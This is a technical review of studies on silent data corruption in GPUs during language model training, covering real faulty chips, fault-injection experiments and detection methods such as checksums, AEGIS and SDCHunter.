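Zheng and colleagues found nothing in error reports, performance counters, status registers, ECC counts, clock speeds or thermal limits that distinguished faulty GPUs from healthy ones. One faulty GPU took 50 times as long as normal to multiply 64-bit numbers and got every result wrong, so timing that operation would have exposed it. But large language models rarely use that format in training, so the slowdown could go unnoticed there.

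The loss was not much better as a warning. When engineers recorded the intermediate results on faulty GPUs, the first wrong values appeared well before the loss changed. In another test, they ran a job on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including a faulty one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than the fault did. A small unexplained difference in loss is therefore weak evidence of a bad chip unless the two runs are otherwise identical.

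### Measurements that hide the fault

Zheng and colleagues tried to find the first wrong value on two faulty GPUs by adding code that recorded every intermediate result. The error rates fell, and NaNs appeared that had not occurred in the original run. The extra code had probably changed the timing of operations inside the chip enough to hide some errors and trigger others.

Ma and colleagues had a similar problem. Node 14 rarely made errors when they copied values after every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they copied only the weights. The frequent copying left the accelerators idle more often, which seems to have made errors less likely. Nodes 2 and 12 also made no errors with block-level copying, but their gradients were slightly wrong when only the weights were copied.

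The error rates measured inside the blocks are therefore probably lower than those in normal training. The researchers suspect the same effect helps explain why a checksum test on these nodes missed most of the errors. Engineers investigating a live fault face the same difficulty, because closer monitoring makes the chip's workload less like the one that failed.

### One bad run in fifty

Another obstacle is that some faults occur rarely. On one GPU, Lei and colleagues saw the loss diverge in one of 50 identical runs of nanoGPT, a small open-source language model. If each run has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, ten runs in a row will all look normal about 82 percent of the time.

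They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times with the same inputs. One value should have been −8.58 × 10^20. When the faulty GPU got it wrong, it always returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

Lei and colleagues estimate the error rate at about two in a billion, presumably per output value, since three errors in 920,000 repetitions would be more than three per million.

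The engineers also multiplied the two input matrices by different constants and found that errors appeared only for some ranges of values. This may explain why the GPU had passed general stress tests, which could not cover every range of numbers that a real training job produces.

The fault produced only three wrong results, so it was far from random noise. But it did not give the same wrong answer every time, so replaying the computation on the same GPU could reveal it.

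### How far the results carry over

Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty node, whereas a production run might have one bad node among thousands. Averaging over 1,000 replicas would shrink the worst gradient error, 5.1 percent, to about 0.005 percent. Averaging may not prevent drift, because the experiments suggest that even a tiny error can change the course of training. It also does little against enormous values or NaNs.

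Production runs also last much longer. The 2,500-step runs covered about 2.6 billion tokens, while developers of large models train on trillions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have been too short, or their model too small, for a loss spike to appear in pre-training. A fault that appears once a month would most likely have gone unseen in these runs.

The researchers had no physical access to the nodes, so they could not connect the errors to particular components or to changes in temperature. They also could not follow the same faults for months to see whether they got worse, because the provider repaired the nodes and put them back into service.

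Every chip in these experiments had already failed a test or disrupted a job. The provider's tests included a small training run, so they were especially likely to catch nodes that make errors during training. Chips with rarer errors, or with errors that no test triggers, never reached the researchers.

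## Experiments that inject artificial faults into training

Fault injection lets researchers choose where an error occurs, which they cannot do with a faulty chip because they cannot move its defect. They can flip a particular bit in a particular calculation, repeat the run without the flip, and attribute any difference in the results to the flip.

Injected faults may not match real ones, because researchers have to decide what a hardware error looks like. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) describes a trade-off between accuracy and speed. Simulating a chip's circuits gives accurate errors but is far too slow for training experiments, while altering numbers in software is fast but may produce errors that no chip would make. As a compromise, the paper works out which of a network layer's outputs a faulty signal would reach and alters only those. This was fast enough for more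 than 2.9 million training experiments.

Three studies from 2026 inject faults into language model training, each using a different method. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) altered the inputs of individual GPU instructions. For LLM-PRISM, Tyagi and colleagues simulated faults in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU, recorded the resulting errors, and reproduced those error patterns in software. *TrainSDC* uses the crudest method, flipping random bits in the finished output of one part of the model.

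| Study | What the researchers corrupted | Share of steps affected | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Chosen bits in the inputs to matrix-multiply instructions | Usually 1 in 10 | LLaMA-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Patches, rows or scattered values, following simulated circuit faults | From 1 in 1,000 to all | GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters |
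| *TrainSDC* | Four random bits in each of 100,000 values | 1 in 100 | SmolLM2 (135 million) and NanoChat-GPT (124 million) |

Real training runs have far fewer errors than these experiments inject. ByteDance's detector caught one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, and a researcher who injected faults that rarely would wait years for a result. Because the experiments are stress tests, they show which errors do the most harm better than they show how much harm to expect.

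### Why exponent bits do most of the damage

Altenbernd and colleagues first tested every bit position. Their tool flips one bit just before the GPU executes a matrix-multiply instruction and restores it afterwards, so the stored number stays correct and only that calculation goes wrong. They trained the 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps per bit position, injecting faults in one in ten steps.

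Flipping the sign bit, a fraction bit, or any of the three lowest exponent bits had no noticeable effect on the loss. Flipping either of the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flipping any of the top three produced NaNs.

A rule in *TrainSDC* accounts for this order. If j is the position of an exponent bit, counting from 0 at the lowest, flipping it changes the size of a number by

|new value| / |old value| = 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0, or 2^(−2^j) if it was 1

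The reason is that bit j adds 2^j to the exponent, and the exponent is itself a power of two. (The rule assumes that the number is finite before and after the flip.) Combining it with the bit-by-bit results gives:

| Exponent bit j | Factor by which the number grows or shrinks | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 2, 4 and 16 | None noticeable |
| 3 | 256 | Higher loss |
| 4 | 65,536 | Higher loss |
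| 5 | 4.3 billion | NaN |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^19 | NaN |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | NaN |

Small gradients are especially vulnerable because flipping an exponent bit enlarges a number only if the bit was 0. The stored exponent of 1.0 is 127, or 01111111 in binary, so flipping any exponent bit except the highest makes the number smaller. A gradient of 2^−20, about one in a million, has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011. Its bit 4 is 0, so flipping that bit raises the gradient to 0.0625. The same flip would reduce 1.0 to about 0.000015.

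A fault that multiplies a gradient entry by 65,536 can make that entry outweigh all the others in the update, whereas a fault that shrinks it to almost nothing removes only its small contribution.

One result in *TrainSDC* suggests that the harm from corrupted values depends heavily on how many vulnerable 0 bits they contain. Corrupting 10 values at a time in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised its final loss by 0.017. Multiplying all gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass and dividing them by the same amount before the update reduced that increase to 0.0003. This scaling changes nothing on healthy hardware, but it turns many of the vulnerable 0 bits into 1s.

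Flipped fraction and sign bits can still do harm after training. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies models in use. Software that serves many users often stores the keys and values (intermediate results of attention, explained below) for a shared opening text and reuses them for every request that begins with it. The researchers flipped the highest fraction bit or the sign bit of one stored number. In a test where the model had to refuse a request, 11 of 30 flips of the fraction bit led it to add a medical claim after the refusal. Every request with the shared opening uses the same wrong number, whereas in training such an error is one small disturbance among millions of examples.

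### Errors in the forward and backward passes

Altenbernd and colleagues next corrupted one matrix multiplication at a time in the 60-million-parameter model, which used five kinds in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Almost all the measurable increases in loss came from corrupting the backward pass, whose results adjust the weights directly.

The gradient's norm (its length) was normally about 2. With faults in the backward pass, it reached values from 100 to 10^19, and in some runs it became infinite.

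Training software usually guards against large gradients by clipping. If the norm exceeds a limit, which was 1 in these experiments, the software multiplies the whole gradient by

limit / norm

Gradient clipping shortens the gradient without correcting its direction. Suppose the correct gradient is (3, 4) and an error turns it into (3, 4 × 10^19). Clipping it to length 1 produces almost exactly (0, 1). The update has a normal size, but the first weight's gradient is now almost zero. Training continued with clipping, but the loss still rose repeatedly after faults.

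Experiments on real faulty chips gave similar results. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) describes Amazon's experiments on 12 faulty nodes. All the experiments used clipping, but one run at the highest learning rate still diverged.

If the gradient norm is infinite, clipping sets the entire gradient to zero, because the limit divided by infinity is zero, and the model learns nothing from that batch. The weights still change because the Adam optimizer also uses momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. In a large job, one chip's error could waste that step's work on every replica. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, so they could not test this.

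Training went worse with gradient clipping turned off. Adam divides each weight change by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, and one corrupted gradient made that average infinite. Later gradients could not bring the average back down, and dividing by infinity gives zero, so the affected weights stopped changing and training stalled.

Every run with injected faults ended with different weights from the clean run, even when its loss looked normal. Larger weight differences did not always come with a higher loss, much as Ma and colleagues found on real faulty nodes.

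When the researchers injected the same error into different parts of the GPU that do the same work, the final loss stayed within a narrow range. The effect of a fault seems to depend much more on which calculation it corrupts than on which of the identical circuits contains it.

### How often a fault has to strike

To test the effect of frequency, Altenbernd and colleagues flipped the second-highest exponent bit in one backward-pass multiplication at different rates:

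| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| All | 7.38 |

Training had time to recover when faults were rare. When they struck at every step, it had no correct updates to recover with.

They also ran a longer test of 10,000 steps on all three model sizes. They chose the two most damaging places they had found, injected a fault about once every 100 steps, and left each fault active for one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one, and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Clean runs had reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so the faults set training back by roughly a third of the run.

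That averages 30 to 40 lost steps for each of the roughly 100 faults. A single isolated fault might set a run back less, since the run with about one fault in 1,000 steps finished with a normal loss. The timing of a fault may also matter, because a run has less time to recover from a late one.

Tyagi and colleagues found a similar threshold with a very different kind of fault. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Faults in up to 1 percent of steps had no detectable effect on the final perplexity, but damage began at 5 percent.

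### Which permanent faults training absorbed

LLM-PRISM uses the most realistic error patterns of the three studies. Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, collected more than 6,000 patterns by fixing individual signals in the H100's design at 0 or 1. They kept the faults that produced wrong numbers without triggering the chip's own error detection.

The errors followed recognisable patterns. A fault in a matrix core corrupted 3-by-3 patches of the output and always flipped the same bit. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit left most results correct but occasionally produced a very large error. A fault in a cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) corrupted a whole row of numbers.

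The researchers then trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 16 GPUs, with one GPU faulty. They completed 7,664 runs in three number formats: bfloat16 (BF16), the older 16-bit format FP16, and the 8-bit format FP8. For the smaller model, the results were:

| Format | Perplexity within 1 percent of normal | Perplexity off by more than 1 percent | No valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
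| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Training tolerated most of the faults, but these percentages do not show how likely it is to tolerate those from a real faulty chip, because the researchers chose how often each fault would occur. A different mix of rates would have changed every figure in the table.

Averages also hide the worst cases. With FP16 and a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54, but the worst 5 percent of runs had a perplexity of 192 or more. Those runs finished training but produced very bad models.

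Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format and FP16 as the least, because the final perplexities varied least with FP8. Ranking the formats by failed runs reverses the order. On this evidence, FP8 would suit an operator who mainly fears a subtly damaged model, while FP16 would suit one who needs the run to finish.

Their explanation for the difference is also doubtful. They attribute the quiet damage in FP16 partly to a wider range of values, but FP16 has the narrower range, with a largest number of 65,504 against about 3.4 × 10^38 for BF16. The exponent-bit rule suggests a better explanation for these two formats. FP16 has five exponent bits, so a single flip can change a number by a factor of 65,536 at most. In BF16 the factor can be 2^128, which is much more likely to end in a NaN. The rule does not explain why FP8 fails most often. Perhaps FP8's range is so small that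 numbers overflow easily.

#### Where and when the fault strikes

Errors in the weight gradients, the numbers used directly to adjust the weights, did little harm. The software averages these gradients across all 16 GPUs, which dilutes an error from any one GPU, and momentum smooths them over several steps.

Training was much less tolerant of errors in the results of the forward pass or in the gradients that each layer passes back to the one before it. Other calculations on the same GPU use these values before any averaging. At comparable fault rates, about 60 percent of the runs with these errors crashed.

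This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues, who found the forward pass fairly robust. But their faults changed one bit position in the inputs to a single kind of multiplication, while the LLM-PRISM faults could corrupt a patch or a row of finished results, in any layer and sometimes at every step. The forward pass may well tolerate the narrower faults but not the LLM-PRISM ones.

Early faults did more damage than late ones. Perplexity varied more when faults began at step 2,571 than at step 5,142 or 7,713. Early training was also the most vulnerable period in the Amazon experiments on real faulty nodes, which makes this one of the better-supported results.

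#### Four kinds of outcome

Tyagi and colleagues sorted the loss curves into four groups. In the mildest, the loss spiked and then returned to normal. In the second, NaNs appeared so often that the software skipped most updates, and the loss kept rising.

The other two groups of runs showed no obvious warning signs. In one, the runs had no NaNs but settled at a higher loss than they should have. In the other, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the clean run. Neither outcome occurred with FP8, where runs either recovered or failed.

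The larger GPT-2 models whose loss had recovered, or had never visibly changed, still scored lower than clean models on two language tests. The lower scores may not indicate damage, because a small drop could reflect ordinary variation between runs, like the changes Ma and colleagues saw after reshuffling the data.

### Query and key errors that fade from view

*TrainSDC* compares how the parts of a transformer layer respond to identical faults. It measures the largest gap between the faulty run's loss and the clean run's at any step separately from the gap at the last step.

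The two gave different rankings. Errors in the attention values, the feed-forward block and the layer's final output caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest gap at the end. (Errors in the normalisation steps, which rescale numbers between blocks, caused both large jumps and lasting gaps.)

The way attention works explains why query and key errors are so hard to see. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, which gives each of them a score s. An operation called softmax turns the scores into weights w that are positive and add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values v:

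w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

output = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + …

Suppose two tokens have values 10 and 20, and each has a weight of 0.5. The correct output is 15. If a wrong key puts all the weight on the first token, the output is 10. The output stays between 10 and 20 however large the error in the score, as long as no NaN appears. But if an error in a value turns 20 into 1,310,720 (exponent bit 4 again), the output becomes 655,365.

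The model then adds the attention output to the numbers it already had for that token, which further reduces the relative size of a query or key error. Measurements later in the model confirmed that these errors had shrunk, while errors from most other parts still appeared as abnormally large numbers.

Why the damage lasts is less clear. *TrainSDC* attributes it to the weight updates, because the faulty step computes its gradients from the wrong attention pattern and so adjusts the weights to suit that pattern. But an error in the values also leads to wrong gradients, and its effect mostly fades. The measurements follow errors only through the forward pass, so they cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

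The SmolLM2 runs stopped about 800 steps after the first possible fault, so the gaps in loss described as "lasting" might have closed in a longer run. Repeated clean runs differed by less than 0.0005 in final loss, and any larger gap counted as an effect. Altenbernd and colleagues started their clean runs from different random weights, and the results varied by about 0.006. A query or key error could therefore change the final loss by 0.005, ten times the SmolLM2 threshold, and still look like chance in their experiment. This may be another reason why they saw so little harm from errors in the forward pass.

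The ranking held when the researchers changed the layer, the number of corrupted values or the frequency of faults. In one variant they injected faults in only 0.1 percent of steps, or about one step in the whole run, and the query and key errors still left a gap larger than any between clean runs.

### Small errors and hidden errors

An error can go unnoticed because it is small or because the operator is checking the wrong place. Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance tested small errors. They randomly changed 10 percent of the values during training, by 1 percent in one run and 10 percent in another, and compared the loss with that of an unaltered run.

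The loss initially differed by less than 0.1, or less than 5 percent, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. That is a very small effect for so many errors, since even node 11, the worst of the real faulty nodes, got only about 2.9 percent of its attention values wrong.

In bfloat16, though, neighbouring numbers are 0.4 to 0.8 percent apart, so a change of 1 percent is only one to three steps of the lowest fraction bit. Training in this format already produces rounding errors nearly that large in almost every calculation. The test shows that training tolerates a great many small random errors.

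When Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted the multiplication that computes attention scores, the highest scores reached between 3,000 and 3 × 10^20, yet the loss stayed close to normal. Someone watching only the loss would have missed the error, but anyone recording the scores would have seen the jump immediately, since scores normally change smoothly from step to step.

Clipping can hide errors in a similar way. A gradient with a norm of 10^19 has a norm of 1 after clipping, so an engineer has to record the norm before clipping to notice the error.

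An operator who measures the right quantity can find a large hidden error quickly, perhaps within a single step. A small error may be indistinguishable from ordinary rounding differences in any quantity the operator measures, unless the operator repeats exactly the same calculation on healthy hardware and compares the results.

### How far injected faults resemble real ones

In both injection experiments and runs on real faulty chips, the weights can drift while the loss looks normal, the same kind of fault can do very different amounts of damage, and training is more vulnerable when it is early or unstable.

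Injected faults and real defects differ most in the size of the errors. The worst gradient error that Ma and colleagues measured was 5.1 percent, whereas the injected faults increased the gradient norm by up to 19 orders of magnitude. This is partly because the researchers who injected faults looked for damaging bits and calculations, while real defects don't tend to occur in the most harmful places. But the injected range is not impossible, since one of Amazon's real nodes also produced very large gradients.

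The 100,000 corruptions per faulty step in *TrainSDC* are the hardest to match with a real defect, although the number alone is not absurd. The study's Llama model represents each of the 1,024 tokens in a sequence with 2,048 numbers, for a total of about 2.1 million values. Corrupting 100,000 of them affects about 5 percent, which is not far above node 11's rate. The milder version corrupts 10 values, or about five in a million, and several real nodes had rates of that order.

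The pattern is much less plausible. The method picks 100,000 scattered positions and flips four random bits out of 16 in each, so on average it flips the highest exponent bit in a quarter of the values. That bit is 0 in any number smaller than 2, so about 25,000 values would typically become enormous at once. Even the milder version would produce two or three such values each time. By contrast, on four of the 12 real nodes that made errors within a block, the highest average relative error was about 1 or less.

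Real errors are also more regular. ByteDance's execution unit 94 corrupted results at fixed intervals, and another GPU gave only three different wrong answers to the same multiplication. The simulated H100 faults produced patches and rows of wrong values. A defect in a shared part of the chip could corrupt 100,000 values, but the errors would probably appear in related positions and involve similar bit changes.

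*TrainSDC* also treats its faults as transient. A cosmic-ray particle can flip one bit or a few neighbouring ones, but it is hard to think of a one-off event that would flip 400,000 scattered bits and leave the hardware healthy. The comparison between parts of the model is still useful because every part received the same treatment, but the absolute amount of damage is weak evidence about real chips.

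LLM-PRISM comes closer but also has gaps. It gives more weight to single-bit flips, whereas the gate-level simulations in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* found that most bit-flip errors change several bits. Its faults also occur at random, independently at each step, but the errors on real nodes came in bursts.

On one of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested, the timing of faults depended on the numbers in the calculation. None of the three studies injected faults that behaved this way. As a model trains, its weights and gradients change size, so such a fault could cause no errors for weeks and then start causing them at every step. Faults injected at a fixed average rate cannot reproduce this change.

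## Trials of detection methods and what a clean test proves

A faulty chip can leave the training loss looking normal, so operators can't rely on the loss alone to find it. They can also run stress tests, watch for unusual gradients, add checksums to the arithmetic, or replay a computation and compare the result with one from a healthy reference.

Zheng and colleagues compared most of these methods in two kinds of trial at ByteDance. One used GPUs with confirmed faults. In the other, they injected faults into training and counted the steps until each method raised an alarm.

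| Method | Faulty GPUs caught | Injected faults caught | Average delay | Slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | Not tested | Not tested | Training stops |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% | Not tested | Not tested | Training stops |
| PEPPA-X, a stress test with specially chosen inputs | 37.5% | No figure | No figure | Training stops |
| Watching the loss | 25% (together with the gradient norm) | 16% | 127 steps | None |
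| Watching the gradient norm | 25% (together with the loss) | 17% | 109 steps | None |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter, a replay system | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Comparing every intermediate value | 100% | 100% | 0 steps | Over 1,000% |

The trials left out checksum tests, which Lei and colleagues tried separately.

### Stress tests

To run a stress test, an engineer usually takes a machine out of the training job and compares its results with stored correct answers, much as Meta's Fleetscanner does with server processors. If the machine gives a wrong answer, it goes for repair. Otherwise it returns to service.

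ByteDance uses NVIDIA's test suite for its GPUs, Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD). Its engineers also wrote a test that resembles real training. According to Wan and colleagues, every machine in this test loads the same weights and runs one training step on the same input, and the engineers remove any machine whose output differs by even one bit.

The tests in Zheng and colleagues' trial missed most of the faulty GPUs. One test, GPU-Burn, repeatedly runs large matrix multiplications, which heat the chip but cover few kinds of calculation. PEPPA-X did somewhat better by searching for inputs that make an error more likely to affect the result.

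Lei and colleagues had similar results when they tested eight machines that had already produced silent errors. The vendor's diagnostic tests took hours and caught two of the eight machines.

The main drawback of testing is lost training time. If 10,000 GPUs stop for an eight-hour test, the operator loses 80,000 GPU-hours. Testing can also cause new problems. Wan and colleagues traced one training slowdown to the EUD diagnostic, which had removed a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed.

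### Why an earlier paper reports about 70 percent

Wan and colleagues reported a 70 percent success rate for EUD in ByteDance's clusters. A year later, Lei and colleagues found a rate of two in eight (25 percent) at the same company.

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to earlier screening. All eight of their GPUs had passed strict stress tests before entering the training cluster, so the tests had already removed GPUs whose faults were easy to detect.

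Suppose that 100 faulty GPUs arrive at a data centre and a tool catches 70 of them. The other 30 go into service. If engineers later run the same tool on those 30, it will probably catch only a few, because it missed them all before. It might catch some whose faults have worsened or happen to show up this time. The same tool would then catch 70 percent of faulty new GPUs but a much lower share of faulty GPUs in service.

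This explanation is plausible, but the numbers are small. With two successes in eight, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 65 percent, so the true rates could be much closer together than 25 and 70 percent. The 70 percent is also probably too high, because the total includes only faulty GPUs that some method has found.

### Watching the loss and the gradient

Training software already calculates the loss and usually the gradient norm, so monitoring them adds almost no computation. A monitor compares each new value with recent ones and raises an alarm after a large change. ByteDance's system treats a NaN or a fivefold increase in either quantity as a sign of a problem.

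Such a monitor can catch only errors large enough to stand out from normal variation in training. *Training with Confidence* (2025), a paper on silent errors in training, adds that developers often check these signals only periodically and that an odd value gives little hint of its cause.

Even when loss monitoring detected an error in the injection trial, it took 127 steps on average. Wan and colleagues mention 100 steps as a typical interval between checkpoints, so the software would often have saved a corrupted model before the alarm.

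That average also covers only the 16 percent of faults that the monitor caught, since the other 84 percent never set off an alarm and have no delay to measure. A monitor that caught only the most obvious errors could have a very short average delay while missing nearly all faults.

Checking the Adam optimizer's running averages against limits worked better. Engineers can calculate how large these averages should get. One enormous gradient can push an average past its limit and keep it there for many steps, even if the loss soon recovers. An error within the normal range doesn't push the average past its limit, which is probably why this method still missed half of the faulty GPUs.

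Hardware Sentinel, the crash-analysis system that Meta found very useful on its processors, caught only 17.5 percent of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues write that once anything abnormal appears in a GPU's logs, it is too late to detect the corruption.

### Checksum tests

A checksum test uses a property of matrix multiplication to check a large calculation with a much smaller one. If **1** is a column of ones, multiplying a matrix by it adds up each row. For any matrices A and B,

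(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

The left side multiplies A by B and then adds up each row of the result. The right side adds up each row of B first and then multiplies A by those sums, and the two sides must agree.

If matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

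If a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42, and the mismatch exposes the error and the row it is in.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but the check takes only n². For n = 4,096, the check adds one multiplication for every 4,096. The actual overhead is higher because the chip also has to add up and move the numbers.

Two errors in the same row can cancel out. If the chip had returned 20 and 21 instead of 19 and 22, the row would still add up to 41. Some schemes for whole-number arithmetic compare only remainders and can also miss errors that change the sum. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes one that uses remainders after division by 239, so it would miss any error that changed the sum by exactly 239.

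### Why checksums failed in one study and worked in another

With fractional numbers, the two sides rarely match exactly even on healthy hardware, because each involves different rounding. Engineers therefore have to choose a threshold, and an alarm goes off only if the difference exceeds it.

Ma and colleagues used a threshold from numerical theory:

difference > k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

Here k is the number of products that go into each result, u measures how coarsely the number format rounds, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ measure the size of the matrices. The theory behind it requires k × u to be no more than 0.01. For k = 4,096:

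| Number format | u | k × u |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (float32) | 0.00000012 | 0.0005 |
| FP16 | 0.00098 | 4 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 32 |

The threshold is therefore valid for float32 but not for bfloat16. When Ma and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

They then trained a smaller model entirely in float32. The check often raised alarms on node 14 but rarely or never on the other faulty nodes. They concluded that checksums could not detect silent data corruption reliably and that repeating the computation might be the best option.

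They suggest several reasons for the misses. The theoretical threshold allows for the worst possible rounding, so real errors can fall below it. They estimate that even node 10's errors would have changed a row sum by a factor of only about five, which was probably too little to detect. The checks also left the accelerators idle more often, which may have prevented some errors. Other errors may have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

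The switch to float32 could also have stopped errors caused by a fault in the bfloat16 circuits, because the model no longer used them. Chips may use different circuits for different number formats, and some of ByteDance's GPUs failed in one format but not in another.

#### Adding up the numbers before rounding

Lei and colleagues kept the training in bfloat16 but changed how they calculated the checksum. When a GPU multiplies bfloat16 matrices, it normally adds up the products in float32 and rounds each finished result to bfloat16. Their detector, AEGIS, adds up each row before that rounding.

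Suppose a row contains 2,048 results between 256 and 512. In that range, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2 apart, so rounding can change each result by up to 1. Over the row, the rounding errors typically add up to about 26, which would hide an error of 5 in one result. Neighbouring float32 numbers in the same range are about 0.00003 apart, so an error of 5 would stand out.

Lei and colleagues also measured the improvement. They took the median difference between the two sides on healthy hardware as their unit and injected errors of various sizes:

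| Size of the injected error | Caught with bfloat16 sums | Caught with float32 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times the median | 0% | 80% |
| Equal to the median | 0% | 98% |
| 10 times | 19% | 100% |
| 100 times | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 times | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 times | 100% | 100% |

In production, sums of the rounded bfloat16 results never led them to a faulty GPU. All their confirmed checksum detections used float32 sums.

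AEGIS also replaces the theoretical threshold with one based on recent differences. The normal difference depends on the size of the numbers in the model, which changes slowly during training. If a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS raises the threshold, for example by doubling it, then lowers it again after a period without alarms.

The two studies do not really contradict each other. Ma and colleagues showed that the standard checksum test works badly, and Lei and colleagues changed the features that made it fail.

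*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) sets the threshold differently. It uses about 80 million measurements from error-free bfloat16 multiplications to estimate how large the difference gets in extremely rare cases, then sets the threshold so that about one error-free multiplication in a million raises a false alarm.

One false alarm per million multiplications may still be too many for a large cluster. If 10,000 GPUs each did 1,000 such multiplications a second (an invented figure), there would be ten false alarms every second. A checksum test on that scale needs a second step to separate real errors from rounding.

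### How AEGIS confirms an error

When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the row with the largest difference and the inputs needed to recalculate it. It recalculates the row when the GPU would otherwise be idle, usually while waiting for data from another part of the model. If the new result differs from the saved one by even one bit, AEGIS reports an error. Otherwise it treats the alarm as rounding noise.

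AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training software often throws away intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. AEGIS computes a short fingerprint of the results each time, and on healthy hardware the two fingerprints must match.

For attention, AEGIS uses a special checksum. In the backward pass, the software calculates the gradient of the values, dV, from the gradient of the attention output, dO, and the attention weights P:

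dV = PᵀdO

The weights for each token add up to 1, so this calculation redistributes the numbers within each column of dO, and the matching column of dV must have the same total. A mismatch can reveal an error in this calculation or in an earlier one that produced the weights.

In AEGIS's deployment, fingerprints of repeated work found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. The comparison puts checksums at a disadvantage, because AEGIS ran them on only a sample of multiplications to save time.

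AEGIS detected all eight faulty machines, while the vendor's tests detected two of them. No single type of check caught all eight. The researchers ran a training job ten times on each machine because a single run might have missed an intermittent fault.

With full checking, AEGIS slowed training by 1.6 percent on average when it summed only rows. Summing columns as well covered more of the backward pass but raised the average slowdown to 2.35 percent. Sampling reduced the slowdown to 0.86 percent in production.

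AEGIS also issues a warning if one GPU's checksum difference is vastly larger (for example, a million times) than those of other GPUs doing the same work. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from one suspicious GPU whose fault nobody could reproduce. Another three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and may have been false alarms.

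#### Errors that repeat exactly

AEGIS seems to repeat a suspicious calculation on the same GPU, since it sends no extra data between chips. If the repeat gives exactly the same wrong answer, AEGIS will dismiss the alarm. The repeat may run on a different execution unit of the GPU, which would expose a fault in just one unit. An error that affected both calculations equally would still go undetected.

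Every fault that Lei and colleagues observed was unpredictable. But AEGIS would have had trouble finding a fault that always gave the same result, because it confirms an error only when two calculations disagree.

### Replay against a healthy reference

SDCHunter, the diagnosis system that Zheng and colleagues built, compares results from different GPUs. This works only if healthy GPUs give identical results down to the last bit. ByteDance therefore fixes the order of calculations and of messages between machines, and records any random choices so that it can repeat them. Zheng and colleagues found that these measures changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 percent and reduced debugging time by 70 percent.

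After a loss spike or an unexplained crash, SDCHunter returns to a checkpoint and splits the cluster into two halves, which each hold complete copies of the model and train on the same data. Each copy consists of several stages on different GPUs, and SDCHunter hashes the numbers that pass from one stage to the next. If the hashes from two copies differ, at least one copy contains a faulty GPU.

When two copies disagree, SDCHunter runs a third on spare machines to find out which is wrong. The replay takes fewer than 100 steps, and the main job can continue without the suspect machines within an hour. The method doesn't help if every chip shares the same fault, because all the copies then agree.

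SDCHunter then repeats the failed step on the suspect group and a healthy one. This time it compares the results layer by layer until it finds the first difference, which identifies the operation and GPU responsible. This takes less than another hour, and the training job does not have to wait.

Dividing the work this way limits the slowdown. Checking the results of every GPU operation made a run take nearly eight times as long, while checking only the numbers sent between GPUs added about 4 percent to the running time.

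An older ByteDance method finds a bad machine by replaying the job twice with different groupings. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first replay uses six groups of four consecutively numbered machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. For the second, the engineers group machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups.

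This method works only if the fault appears in both replays. If the fault appears in half of all replays, the engineers will find the machine only a quarter of the time.

#### How much the 100 percent means

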